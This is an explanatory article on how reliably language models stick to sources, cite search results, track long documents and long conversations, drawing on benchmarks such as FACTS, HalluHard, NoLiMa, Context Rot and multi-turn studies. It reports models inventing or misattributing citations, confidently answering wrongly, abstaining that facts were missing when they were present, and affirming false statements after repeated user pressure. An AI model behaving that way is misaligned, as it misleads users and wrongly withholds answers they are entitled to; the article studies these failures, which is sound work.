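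But the same habit produces harmful errors when the model's knowledge is outdated or irrelevant. Suppose a company's annual report refers to "the chief executive" without a name, and a summary supplies the name of someone who left the previous year. The reader cannot tell that the name came from the model's training and the rest from the report. Models cannot always distinguish harmless additions from harmful ones, so it is sensible to instruct them to add nothing to legal and medical summaries, even though this excludes some useful context.

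### Google DeepMind's grounding test

Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding test requires models to write longer answers based on a document. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes the first version, which had 1,719 tasks with documents of up to 32,000 tokens. The designers left out tasks that needed creativity, mathematics or complex reasoning, so a model could do well by accurately reporting what was in the document.

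Three language models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, judged each answer in two stages. They first checked whether the answer was eligible, meaning that it adequately addressed the user's request, and then whether the document supported it. Without the first stage, a model could get a high score by copying one safe sentence. Using judges from different developers reduced the risk that one judge's bias toward its own developer's models would decide the ranking.

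Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark in December and put Kaggle, a platform for data science competitions, in charge of testing models and keeping some of the tasks private. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) reports scores of 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 36.2% for o3. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.2%, according to The Aggregate Digest.

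The gap between o3 and GPT-5 is the most useful of these results for the question about reasoning. Both are OpenAI reasoning models, released four months apart, but GPT-5 scored nearly twice as high, which shows that a reasoning model can do much better than o3 did. The published score does not separate answers that failed to address the request from answers that went beyond the document, so it does not show which problem held o3 back.

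Gemini 3 Pro's result suggests that keeping to a source and knowing facts are separate skills. Although newer, it scored five points lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the second version of the test has about as many tasks as the first, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. In March, GPT-5.2 led in grounding, while Gemini 3.1 Pro led in the suite's tests of search and of recalling facts without search. A general-knowledge score would therefore be little help in choosing a model to summarise contracts.

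GPT-5.2's score means the judges rejected almost a quarter of its answers. This rate can't be compared with Vectara's lowest rate of 3.3%, because FACTS uses different tasks, requires longer answers and also counts unhelpful answers as failures. In both tests, models were given the source and still sometimes failed.

### How a search can go wrong

Search adds steps at which an answer can fail. The model must write a search query, select some of the results, read them, and write an answer that cites sources for its claims.

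A model may fail to find a source because nobody has published the answer, the publisher blocks automated readers or the query leaves out an essential detail. Even when the right page is among the results, the model may instead use a copied article, an outdated page or the source of a false rumour. It may also receive only the short extract that a search engine displays. For example, an extract from a medical guideline might give a recommended dose but leave out the next sentence, which excludes patients with kidney disease. Finally, the model may attach a citation to the wrong claim, or cite a page that covers the subject but doesn't support what the model wrote.

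If each of the four steps succeeded 95% of the time, and failures were independent, all four would succeed about 81% of the time. Users see only the final answer, which can look just as well sourced when a step has failed. Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results, carry the same risks and reach people who never chose to ask a chatbot.

### Tests on news

In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025), Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested how well eight chatbots with web search could find and cite news articles. They gave the chatbots excerpts from 200 articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article among the first three results.

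The chatbots still got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Many of the links were broken, including 154 of the 200 that Grok 3 supplied. Only two developers, OpenAI and Microsoft, replied to the researchers, and neither addressed the specific findings.

This is a strong result about those products because the comparison with Google showed that the right page was easy to find, and the task required no interpretation. But few people use a chatbot to trace an excerpt, so the 60% figure does not measure how often ordinary answers about the news were wrong.

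In October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study of how AI assistants answer ordinary questions about the news. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions in 14 languages. They assessed about 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them and a problem of some kind in 81%.

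Both percentages cover more than hallucination, because the journalists also marked answers down for missing context and for failing to separate opinion from fact. Sourcing was the most common serious problem, affecting 31% of answers with faults such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. Major accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, so the overall average doesn't represent any of the four assistants well.

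Human experts assessed the answers, which is an advantage over the automated judges used in most other tests. But public broadcasters compete with these assistants for audiences and have an interest in careful attribution, so they may have been stricter than ordinary readers. They collected the answers in May and June 2025, before the release of GPT-5, so the results describe older products.

The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. In August it reported that multiple models had given it misinformation both before and after it wrote about the claims. Before anyone has checked a rumour, a search may find only people repeating it. Once a correction is online, a model that repeats the rumour has either failed to find the correction, found it and not used it, or not searched at all. The finding shows that publishing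 a correction did not always fix the answers. It does not show how often chatbots repeat false claims in general, because a fact-checker asks about claims that have already misled people.

### The same model with search on and off

None of these tests shows how much worse the answers would have been without search. Fan and colleagues measured this for two models released in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 with thinking. Their benchmark, HalluHard, has 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. One asks how survival analysis handles patients whose outcomes are unknown. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. The tested model must support its factual claims with citations.

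For the first three subjects, an automated judge picks out individual claims, searches for the cited works and reads their full text where it can. A claim counts as hallucinated if the reference is wrong or the source does not support the content. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks them for invented software packages, functions and options, and marks the whole answer as hallucinated if it finds one. The table gives the hallucination rate first without search, then with it.

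| Subject | GPT-5.2 with thinking, search off → on | Claude Opus 4.5, search off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. It did not help GPT-5.2 with law or Opus 4.5 with programming, where the rates rose slightly, though the rises could be due to chance. The rates without search are high partly because the test requires references, which a model without search has to produce from memory. The questions are also deliberately hard, so 30% is not an estimate of how often these models hallucinate when people ask about everyday matters such as train times or recipes.

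For research papers, Fan and colleagues also report how often the reference itself failed, because the work did not exist or its details were wrong. The last two columns below show the share of claims that cite a real source that does not support them, calculated by subtracting this rate from the overall rate.

| Model | Search | Reference wrong or invented | Real source, claim unsupported | Claim supported |
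|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | Off | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | On | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | On | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search removed most of the bad references, which include wholly invented works, from both models' answers. However, nearly half of GPT-5.2's claims still cited a real paper that did not support them, almost the same share as without search. For Opus 4.5, search halved the share of such claims.

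An unsupported claim with a real citation is harder to detect than an invented reference. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge", with a correct reference to the paper by Wei and colleagues. The paper exists and is about SimpleQA, but the benchmark's questions must have answers that do not change over time. Checking only that the paper exists would not reveal the error.

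Part of the difference between the two models may come from their choice of sources. Opus 4.5 cited encyclopaedia-style pages more often, while GPT-5.2 more often retrieved research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open directly from the links they found. GPT-5.2 may therefore have chosen better sources and then written about them without reading them in full. In this test, a model would do better with a summary it could easily read than with the original paper, although a researcher might prefer the original.

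The judge could also have contributed to the gap, since it also has to retrieve and read each source. On over 120 claims about research papers, it agreed with the consensus of two human annotators 97.0% of the time on references and 87.9% of the time on content. The annotators agreed with each other on content 92.5% of the time. Errors of this size make the exact rates uncertain, but they are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 46% and 23% unless the judge was much less accurate on the sources GPT-5.2 preferred.

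### When the source is good and present

A model that has found the right document and can read all of it does not need to guess the facts it contains, but it can still add something from memory, misread a qualification or draw a conclusion that the document does not support. The FACTS and Vectara tests measure these errors most directly because they leave out the search. The best models failed much less often than the worst, so developers can reduce these errors, but none of the models discussed here avoided them completely.

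Fan and colleagues think unsupported details in cited answers are the easier part of the problem to fix. They expect more computation when answering and better reading of the underlying documents to help. They think obscure facts will remain difficult because new ones keep appearing.

One remedy is to check each claim against its source before the user sees it. Suppose 30 of 100 claims are unsupported, and a checker is right 88% of the time about both supported and unsupported claims. Deleting every claim it rejects would remove about 26 of the 30 bad claims and 8 of the 70 good ones. Of the roughly 65 left, about 5.5% would be unsupported. This would be a large improvement on 30%, but it depends on the checker's mistakes being unrelated to the model's. If both misread the same ambiguous sentence, the checker would approve the unsupported claim.

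Checking an answer by hand takes much longer than reading it. The two postgraduate students who annotated claims for HalluHard needed around ten hours for ten answers, because they first had to understand the cited papers.

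## Do models keep track of a long document?

A model can miss the sentence that answers a question even when the whole document fits inside its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Developers now advertise windows of a million tokens (roughly 750,000 words) or more, but that figure is only the length the software will accept. In 2025 several research teams found that models did much worse on longer inputs, even ones well below the limit. Tests from 2026 show that some models have largely overcome this on simple questions, though even the best can still fail when the document contains passages that resemble the answer.

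### Why a model can miss what it has been given

Language models use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier text. Before producing each token, the model gives every earlier token a relevance score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose one token in a document matters and its score is 10 points above all the others, which are equal. In a document of n tokens, its weight is

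e¹⁰ ÷ (e¹⁰ + n − 1)

The token's weight is 96% at 1,000 tokens, 18% at 100,000 and 2% at a million. To keep the weight constant while the document grows a hundredfold, the model must raise the token's lead by ln 100, or about 4.6 points. Real models run many attention mechanisms at once and can learn to make them sharper, so the formula explains why long inputs are harder but doesn't predict how often a model will fail.

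Similar passages divide the attention weight among them. If eight other tokens score as high as the right one, the right one gets at most a ninth of the total weight, even in a short document.

A model can find the right passage more easily when the passage shares words with the question. Suppose a manager asks whether her company can leave a contract if a rival buys the supplier. The clause she needs may use only the phrase "change of control", so the model has to connect the two by meaning, and the clause will probably stand out less from the rest of the contract.

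In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models used information better when it was near the beginning or end of the input than when it was in the middle.

### Tests that became too easy

Also in 2023, Greg Kamradt published the "needle in a haystack" test. He hid a sentence (the needle) at various depths in a long series of Paul Graham's essays and asked the model about it. Leading models soon got nearly perfect scores, which encouraged people to believe that the models could read anything that fit in the context window.

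The needle-in-a-haystack test is easy because the question repeats words from the needle, so the model can find it by matching them. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) adds that the needle stands out because it is unrelated to the surrounding text, and that finding a single sentence is a poor substitute for what people need from a book.

Models now seem less likely to miss facts in the middle of a long input. In 2025 Chroma, a company that makes a search database for AI applications, placed a fact at 11 different positions in its own needle test and found no notable difference in how well models retrieved it. In a September 2026 retest, Queen and Zou classed the tendency to miss facts in the middle of long inputs as an expired flaw.

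### Questions that share no words with the answer

In *NoLiMa* (2025), Ali Modarressi and colleagues removed the matching words between the question and the "needle", the sentence the model has to find in a long text. One needle says that a character called Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum, and the question asks which character has been to Helsinki. To answer, the model has to know that the museum is in Helsinki. According to Chroma, 72.4% of the needle-question pairs require outside knowledge of this kind. The need for outside knowledge does not explain a decline with length, because the model needs the same knowledge in a short text.

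The study tested 12 models, all advertised as handling at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, ten scored less than half what they had on short texts. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%. Asking models to reason before answering helped, but did not remove the decline.

*NoLiMa* uses such scores to calculate a model's "effective length", the longest tested input on which the model keeps at least 85% of its short-text score. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts, so its threshold is 84.4%. It scored 89.2% at 8,000 tokens and 81.6% at 16,000, so its effective length is 8,000 tokens, a sixteenth of the advertised 128,000. GPT-4.1's effective length is 16,000 tokens, out of an advertised million.

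These figures depend on the threshold. If it were 80% instead of 85%, GPT-4o's effective length would double to 16,000. A model that scored 40% at every length would also have a longer effective length than GPT-4o, despite its low scores. The raw scores are more informative, and most of the 12 models scored poorly at lengths that a single long report can reach.

### "Context rot" in 18 models

The phrase "context rot" became popular after Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), which tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3. Chroma kept each task the same and varied the amount of text around it. The needle tests, in which a model must find a fact (the "needle") placed in a long text, used eight lengths, up to each model's limit. Performance fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the question and the needle were less similar in meaning.

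Chroma then added distractors, which resembled the needle but didn't answer the question. The question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?" and the needle was advice to write every week. A distractor gave the best advice from a college *professor*, which was to write every day. Even one distractor lowered performance, four lowered it further, and the harm grew as the input got longer. GPT models most often gave a confident wrong answer, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to respond that they could find no answer.

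In a more realistic test, models answered 306 questions about a user's past chats. They received either the whole history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. The gap was widest for Claude models, largely because they abstained. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, answered that the chat history did not give the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting, although both dates were there. The model lost track of the context but did not invent a fact, so a test that counted only hallucinations would miss this error.

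In the last task, models had to copy a text that repeated one word up to 10,000 times, with a single different word somewhere in it. Accuracy fell with length in every model family. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes produced strings of unrelated characters, and a small Qwen model wrote that it needed a break and might go to the beach. Models placed the different word most accurately when it came early in the text.

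Some of these results don't show harm from length alone. The whole chat history contained similar passages as well as more text, and the copying task required a longer output as well as a longer input. Models also did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding essays without changing their length, which doesn't fit the simple account of diluted attention. Chroma doesn't claim to know why. Its product selects short passages to send to models, so it benefits if developers do this, but it published its code so that others can check the results.

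The study plots its declines at each length but gives no overall figure for them. "Context rot" therefore describes a downward trend seen in many tests, and it would be wrong to quote it as a rate.

### Longer inputs with nothing to search for

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to remove the need to search for relevant facts. They took problems that models could solve in a short prompt, put the facts at the start and the question at the end, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. To check that the model could still find the facts, they separately asked it to recite the problem word for word.

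With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy on those problems fell by 24.2%. The team then replaced the essays with blank spaces, and finally masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, with 30,000 tokens of filler.

| Model | Filler | Adding three listed numbers | School mathematics | Multiple choice | Programming |
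|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Masked | −50.0 | −19.6 | −21.1 | −50.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Masked | −34.0 | −15.1 | −11.8 | −7.9 |
| GPT-4o | Spaces | 0 | −7.0 | −1.0 | −3.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 | Spaces | 0 | +6.2 | −3.9 | −1.8 |

Diluted attention cannot explain the losses with masked filler, because the masked tokens received no weight. Distance may explain part of them, because the facts were still 30,000 positions from the question and few training examples may have required combining text across such a gap. But when the team put the spaces first and the facts right next to the question, Llama still lost up to 20% and Mistral up to 17%, so distance was not the whole cause.

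The evidence is much weaker for the larger commercial models. GPT-4o solved about five fewer of the 164 programming problems, and Gemini improved at mathematics. The team did not measure recitation in these models, partly because the models sometimes refused to recite long inputs, so some errors could be failures to find the facts. The study also tested a Claude model, but the published figures for two of its four tasks are identical, which suggests a copying error, so I have left them out of the table.

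As a remedy, Du and colleagues suggest having the model recite the relevant facts and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt. This raised Mistral's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7% on school mathematics with about 26,000 tokens of filler. GPT-4o gained at most four points on a standard test of answering questions from long documents.

### What current models can do

Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026) partly retested the NoLiMa questions in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*. They put the NoLiMa needles into texts of 10,000 to a million characters. A million characters is about 200,000 tokens, six times the length at which most of the original models had lost half their score. Models had to name the lines that supported their answers. In one version, the researchers also supplied the linking fact in a second sentence elsewhere in the text. In the Helsinki example, that fact would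 be the museum's location.

In that version, Gemini 3 Flash cited the main needle 99.5% of the time and GPT-5 95.1%. The rate was 78.5% for the open model GLM-5.2, 71.3% for GPT-4o, 64.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 26.1% for gpt-oss-120b. Some leading models therefore no longer show the decline that *NoLiMa* reported, but other models still do. Each length had only 16 combinations of needle and position, so one answer changes the score at that length by about six points. The needles had also been public since 2025, and newer models may have trained on them.

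Most of the models in this retest date from 2025. Banerjee and colleagues tested two newer ones, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, only on a different task, which was answering questions about one of 11 research papers. Small models still decline steeply. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that the 2025 model Qwen3-4B scored 30.6% on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens and 4.0% at 32,000. On ordinary questions about documents, its score fell only from 85.2% to 75.4% over the same range.

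Near misses remain a serious problem for much stronger models. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, Jain and Velingker (2026) gave models a list of about 26,000 random strings of letters, 128,000 tokens in all, and asked them to find the only five consecutive strings that were in alphabetical order. They then planted eight near misses, which were sequences in alphabetical order except for one swapped pair. In one version they scattered these through the list, and in another they put them close to the right answer. The table shows accuracy with reasoning set to high.

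| Model | No near misses | Near misses scattered | Near misses clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 1% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 2% | 64% |

The length was the same in all three columns, so length alone cannot explain the collapse. The models failed mainly because they ran out of output tokens. They could write at most 16,000, and checking candidates all over the list uses them up quickly. With a limit of 128,000 output tokens, GPT-5.4 got 92% right on the version without near misses. That fell to 10% with shorter strings, which fit 60,000 strings into a list of the same token length.

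Lists of random letters are also an extreme case. When Jain and Velingker used words from real documents, scattered near misses lowered Opus 4.6's score only from 61% to 49%, and GPT-5.4's stayed at 36%. Someone searching a contract with five almost identical clauses would probably still have more trouble than someone searching a longer contract with only one clause of that kind.

The best scores on realistic questions are now high. Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced AA-LCR, in which a model must combine information from several long documents, such as company reports. In mid-November 2026, *AA-LCR v1.1* listed Kimi K3 first with 88.7%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 88.3%. The original version had 100 questions. If the current one has about as many, the 0.4-point gap could easily be due to chance.

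Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6.2 Sol first for accuracy, with 98.9%, in another of its tests, which uses long and fragmented medical records. The test's main score also requires a response to be complete. Completeness matters because a summary of a patient's record can be accurate in every sentence and still leave out an allergy.

Neither test shows whether length lowers a model's score, because the published results do not compare the same questions at different lengths. A model that scored 88.7% with inputs of up to 100,000 tokens might score 89% or 99% if given only the relevant pages.

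Distracting passages, which Chroma found harmful in 2025, still hurt performance in at least three flagship models from 2026. The decline on questions that share no words with the passage that answers them persists in some models and has nearly disappeared in others. The 2026 tests did not repeat Chroma's copying task or shuffled essays, or the blank and masked filler that Du and colleagues used, so they don't show whether those effects persist in current models.

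### When a shorter input is worse

Chroma recommends giving the model less text, as do Du and colleagues, but this works only if someone knows what to leave out. For Chroma's short prompts, people had already marked the relevant parts of the chat history. Automatic search does less well. When Banerjee and colleagues searched 609 news articles for questions that needed two to four facts, the top ten passages included at least one of the facts for 82% of questions, but all the facts needed for only 19%.

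With the 11 research papers, all five models tested did better when given whole papers than when given selected paragraphs. Opus 4.6 scored 0.70 with whole papers and 0.57 with the best selection. There were only 38 answerable questions. Still, when a document fits comfortably in a strong model's context window, cutting the text may well do more harm than good.

### A test of length alone

To test whether length itself still makes a model's answers worse, researchers would have to lengthen the input while keeping the answer trivial to find. They could write 1,000 new questions, each with a short passage that contains the answer, and present every question in three ways. The first would have only the passage and the question. The second would add a long stretch of neutral filler before both, and the third would put the same filler between them. In the prompt, the researchers would state where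 the passage is, and they would let the model reason at length.

Running the short version twice would show how many answers change by chance. With 1,000 questions, the test could detect small losses in accuracy. If 50 answers changed from right to wrong in a long version and 20 changed from wrong to right, the net loss of three percentage points would be more than three times its standard error.

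If the model did no worse on either long version than on the repeated short one, length alone would no longer harm it at that size, and its remaining failures on long documents would come from searching and from similar passages. If it did worse only when the filler separated the passage from the question, that would suggest distance was the cause, and repeating the passage next to the question should fix it. If it did worse on both long versions, developers would have a reason to shorten inputs even when the model can find everything it needs. With 500,000 tokens of filler, the two long versions would take about a billion input tokens per model, so it would make sense to start at 100,000, the upper end of the range AA-LCR already covers.

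## Do models keep track of a long conversation?

Users complain that chatbots stop following instructions partway through a long conversation. In November 2026, Engadget's *The biggest limitations of ChatGPT* said ChatGPT can follow detailed instructions and acknowledge a mistake, then ignore the correction a few prompts later. The article offers little evidence for this. It cites a post on OpenAI's forum, which it acknowledges is one person's experience, reporting that ChatGPT had reused earlier details in a report, presented them as verified, admitted the error and repeated it. It also cites a study of older models, apparently Chroma's *Context Rot*, which mainly varied the length of a single input. Neither the post nor the study shows how often the current GPT-6 models lose track of an instruction.

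### One instruction, several messages

Better evidence comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which ICLR (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, named one of its outstanding papers. The team took 600 complete instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces. The first piece gave the general aim, and each later piece added one detail. For example, they split a school mathematics problem about a boy making snowballs into five pieces, including how many he makes an hour and how many melt.

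Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece of the instruction per message. On most tasks, the conversation ended when the tested model gave a right answer or the user had nothing left to reveal, so the tested model could make several attempts. In two other conditions, it received everything in one message, either as the original instruction or as a bulleted list of all the pieces, and got only one attempt.

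The team ran each instruction ten times per condition on 15 models, all released by spring 2025. The models ranged from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro and the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, scored from 0 to 100. For captions and summaries, the scores measure quality instead of the share of right answers.

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
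|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to software tools | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces. On average, models lost 39% of the score they got with the original instruction. GPT-4.1 was typical, with a loss of 38%. Models kept about 95% of their original performance with the bulleted list, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost similar amounts, 36% and 39%.

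These conversations were not especially long. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became less reliable even when the team split some instructions into only two pieces. But neither model got noticeably worse at translating a ten-sentence document that arrived two sentences at a time. A new sentence mostly leaves the earlier translation intact, whereas a new condition in a programming task can change the whole program. The study is therefore better evidence about instructions that arrive gradually than about how much conversation a model can handle.

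### Building on an early guess

The snowball problem shows how a model could go wrong. The boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. Suppose the user mentions the melting last, after the model has answered "three hours". The model might adjust that answer by calculating that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and take another 1.2 hours to replace. Its new answer, 4.2 hours, would ignore the snowballs that melt during the extra time.

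Laban and colleagues describe a real example in which a user of Llama-3.1-8B wanted a total calorie count. The model's first reply described four pastries that had nothing to do with the problem. By the fourth turn, it was interpreting the user's details correctly but also updating the figures for its own assumptions, which made the calculation needlessly complicated. Its answer included only the calories from mini blueberry muffins, instead of the correct total of 85,000.

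In programming and mathematics, models scored 31 on average when they first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, compared with 64 when they waited until the last fifth. The researchers did not control when models answered, so easier problems may account for some of this gap. In four of the tasks, final answers were 20% to 300% longer than answers to complete instructions, which suggests that models kept material from early guesses that they should have discarded.

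The summary task is direct evidence that models lose track of instructions. Models had to write at most 300 words. They mostly kept to this limit when they received everything at once, but often exceeded it when the conversation ran over several turns. They also neglected documents from the middle of the conversation. Each turn supplied two documents, but by the eighth turn, 20% of the models' citations were to the documents that had just arrived and 8% were to those from the second turn.

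Reminding the model of what the user had said helped, but only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 when the instruction came in pieces. Adding a final message that repeated all the details raised this to 76.6, still well below the 90.9 it scored when the same details came as a list in a new chat. The final message and the list both contained everything the model needed, so the earlier conversation itself must have caused much of the drop in score.

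### Less able or less consistent?

The team compared the ten runs of each instruction to see whether models had become less able or less consistent. They defined "aptitude" as the 90th percentile of the scores, which shows how well a model does in its best runs, and "unreliability" as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% on average but raised unreliability by 112%, to about 50 points.

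The results looked more like a loss of reliability than a loss of aptitude. Suppose a model's average score on ten tasks falls from 90 to 60. It could have lost aptitude, now solving six tasks every time and the other four never, or it could have lost reliability, now solving nine tasks about two times in three.

This measure of aptitude is lenient, though. On a task marked right or wrong, a model that succeeds in three of ten runs has a 90th percentile score of 100. Its success rate could therefore fall from 100% to 30% without any loss of aptitude by this measure. The result shows that models could often still do the tasks in some runs, but a user normally has only one conversation.

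UNIAN's Ukrainian article *Чат-боти ШІ тупішають після тривалого спілкування з людьми* reported that errors can rise by more than 100%, which seems to confuse errors with unreliability. This understates the problem, because Laban and colleagues also summarise their results as a fall in performance from 90% to 65%. If those were success rates, failures would have risen from 10% to 35%, an increase of 250%.

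Lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls randomness in a model's choice of words, did not solve the problem. At the lowest temperature, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 17.8 to 2.8 points on complete instructions but stayed around 30 when instructions came in pieces. Even at this setting, small differences in computation can change a word, and one different word in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

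### Simulated users and newer models

A simulated user who keeps supplying details may not react as a person would. For example, a person who asked about muffins and got a reply about four other pastries would probably object. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their conversations are not representative, but they expect larger losses in real use, because real users misunderstand terms, give up or never provide all the information. This is plausible but unproven. Real users might add to the loss by changing their minds, but they might also prevent much of it by correcting wrong assumptions immediately.

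Automatically written conversations can also contain mistakes that count against the model. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) used a similar design to test whether models can tell when they have enough information to answer. Eight people checked its 504 generated conversations and found a systematic fault. Some details listed as necessary only confirmed what anyone would assume by default, so a model that answered without them would have been wrongly marked as answering too early. After repairs, 423 conversations remained. Laban and colleagues also inspected their conversations and judged about 98% valid, so faults in the simulation are unlikely to explain the 39% drop.

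Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute the cause. They argue that the drop comes from models misunderstanding what the user means, rather than from a lack of ability, and report that a method based on this idea greatly reduces the loss. This only partly contradicts Laban and colleagues, who also found that models usually remained capable of the tasks.

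Training can recover much of the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained models to wait while details were missing, then answer as they would if everything had come in one message. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on instructions split across messages rose from 44.7% to 71.7%, and four other models showed the same trend. This is better evidence that waiting helps than the earlier comparison of early and late answers, although the training also changed how the model wrote its final answer. The paper calls the failure "largely closeable", but this applies to missing details, not to every way a conversation can go wrong.

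Laban's team has since retested its six tasks on newer models. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, published in February 2026, reported that the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python tasks. The improvement may be smaller than these figures suggest, because The Decoder describes the new drop as relative to a single message containing all the pieces, whereas the 39% was relative to the original instruction. Measured against the single message, the 2025 drop would have been about 36%. Developers have released several generations of models since the retest, so 33% is not an estimate for the models people use in late 2026.

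### Repeating a false statement

A user can also mislead a model by repeating something false. Jordan Rodriguez, Zachary Hansen and colleagues at the University of Arizona tested this in a 2026 paper in *Scientific Reports*, "Fallibility, Persuadability, and Correctability of Large Language Models Under Sustained Conversational Misinformation Pressure". According to Financial Express, they wrote 100 false statements, such as "a square has five sides", and repeated them to seven models, up to 50 times in the same chat.

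GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of the 100 statements at first, but after 50 repetitions it accepted 18. In 34 of 100 sequences it rejected a statement, accepted it and then rejected it again. Asking about each statement in 50 separate chats would show how much of this was due to repetition and how much to chance.

When false statements were repeated to them, models affirmed them at rates ranging from about 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12.3% for ChatGPT 3.5. If each model gave 5,000 replies, one for each repetition of each statement, that is about four false affirmations for Claude and 615 for ChatGPT. Models were more likely to affirm false claims that were obscure and had little information online, which are also the errors a user would find hardest to notice.

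All of these models were old by the time the study appeared. GPT-3.5 powered ChatGPT at its launch in 2022, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024. The large difference between them suggests that developers had considerably reduced this weakness by then, but the UNESCO and University College London report on climate answers indicates that persistent users can still succeed.

The Arizona team also showed models their own mistaken replies in new conversations. Four of the models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek, corrected every mistaken reply. Evidently these models had the information to reject the statements, but the earlier conversation had interfered with their use of it. This agrees with Laban and colleagues' advice to start a new chat when a conversation goes wrong.

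### What the software keeps

A model may also lose a detail because the software doesn't send it. A language model does not itself remember the previous message, so the software sends it the earlier conversation along with each new message. When the conversation no longer fits in the context window, the software can't send all of it. Lebanon24's *تقرير يشرح حدود الذاكرة.. كيف يتعامل ChatGPT مع المحادثات الطويلة؟* reports that ChatGPT gradually loses older parts of a long conversation to make room for new ones. A user who gave an important instruction in her first message may still see it on her screen after the model has stopped receiving it.

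Some products use a language model to replace older messages with a summary. This saves space but can lose details that matter later. A summary might omit that a user can travel only at weekends, or weaken it to "prefers weekends". The model might then reasonably suggest a cheap train on Tuesday. The risk grows if the software summarises its own summaries. If each round has a 95% chance of preserving a detail, the detail has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten rounds.

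Memory features carry information from one conversation to another. Typically, a language model picks out facts that seem worth keeping, and the software stores them as notes. In a later chat, the software adds notes that look relevant to the model's input. A detail can go missing because the model never noted it or the software doesn't select the note. A note can also be wrong, for example if "I'm thinking of moving to Lyon" is stored as "lives in Lyon", or out of date if the user has since moved. OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT's Memory does not retain every detail, according to Engadget.

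Yu and colleagues point out that a stored unsupported claim does not by itself show that the error spreads, because a check may catch it before the model relies on it. Without such a check, the model may treat its own earlier mistake as something the user said.

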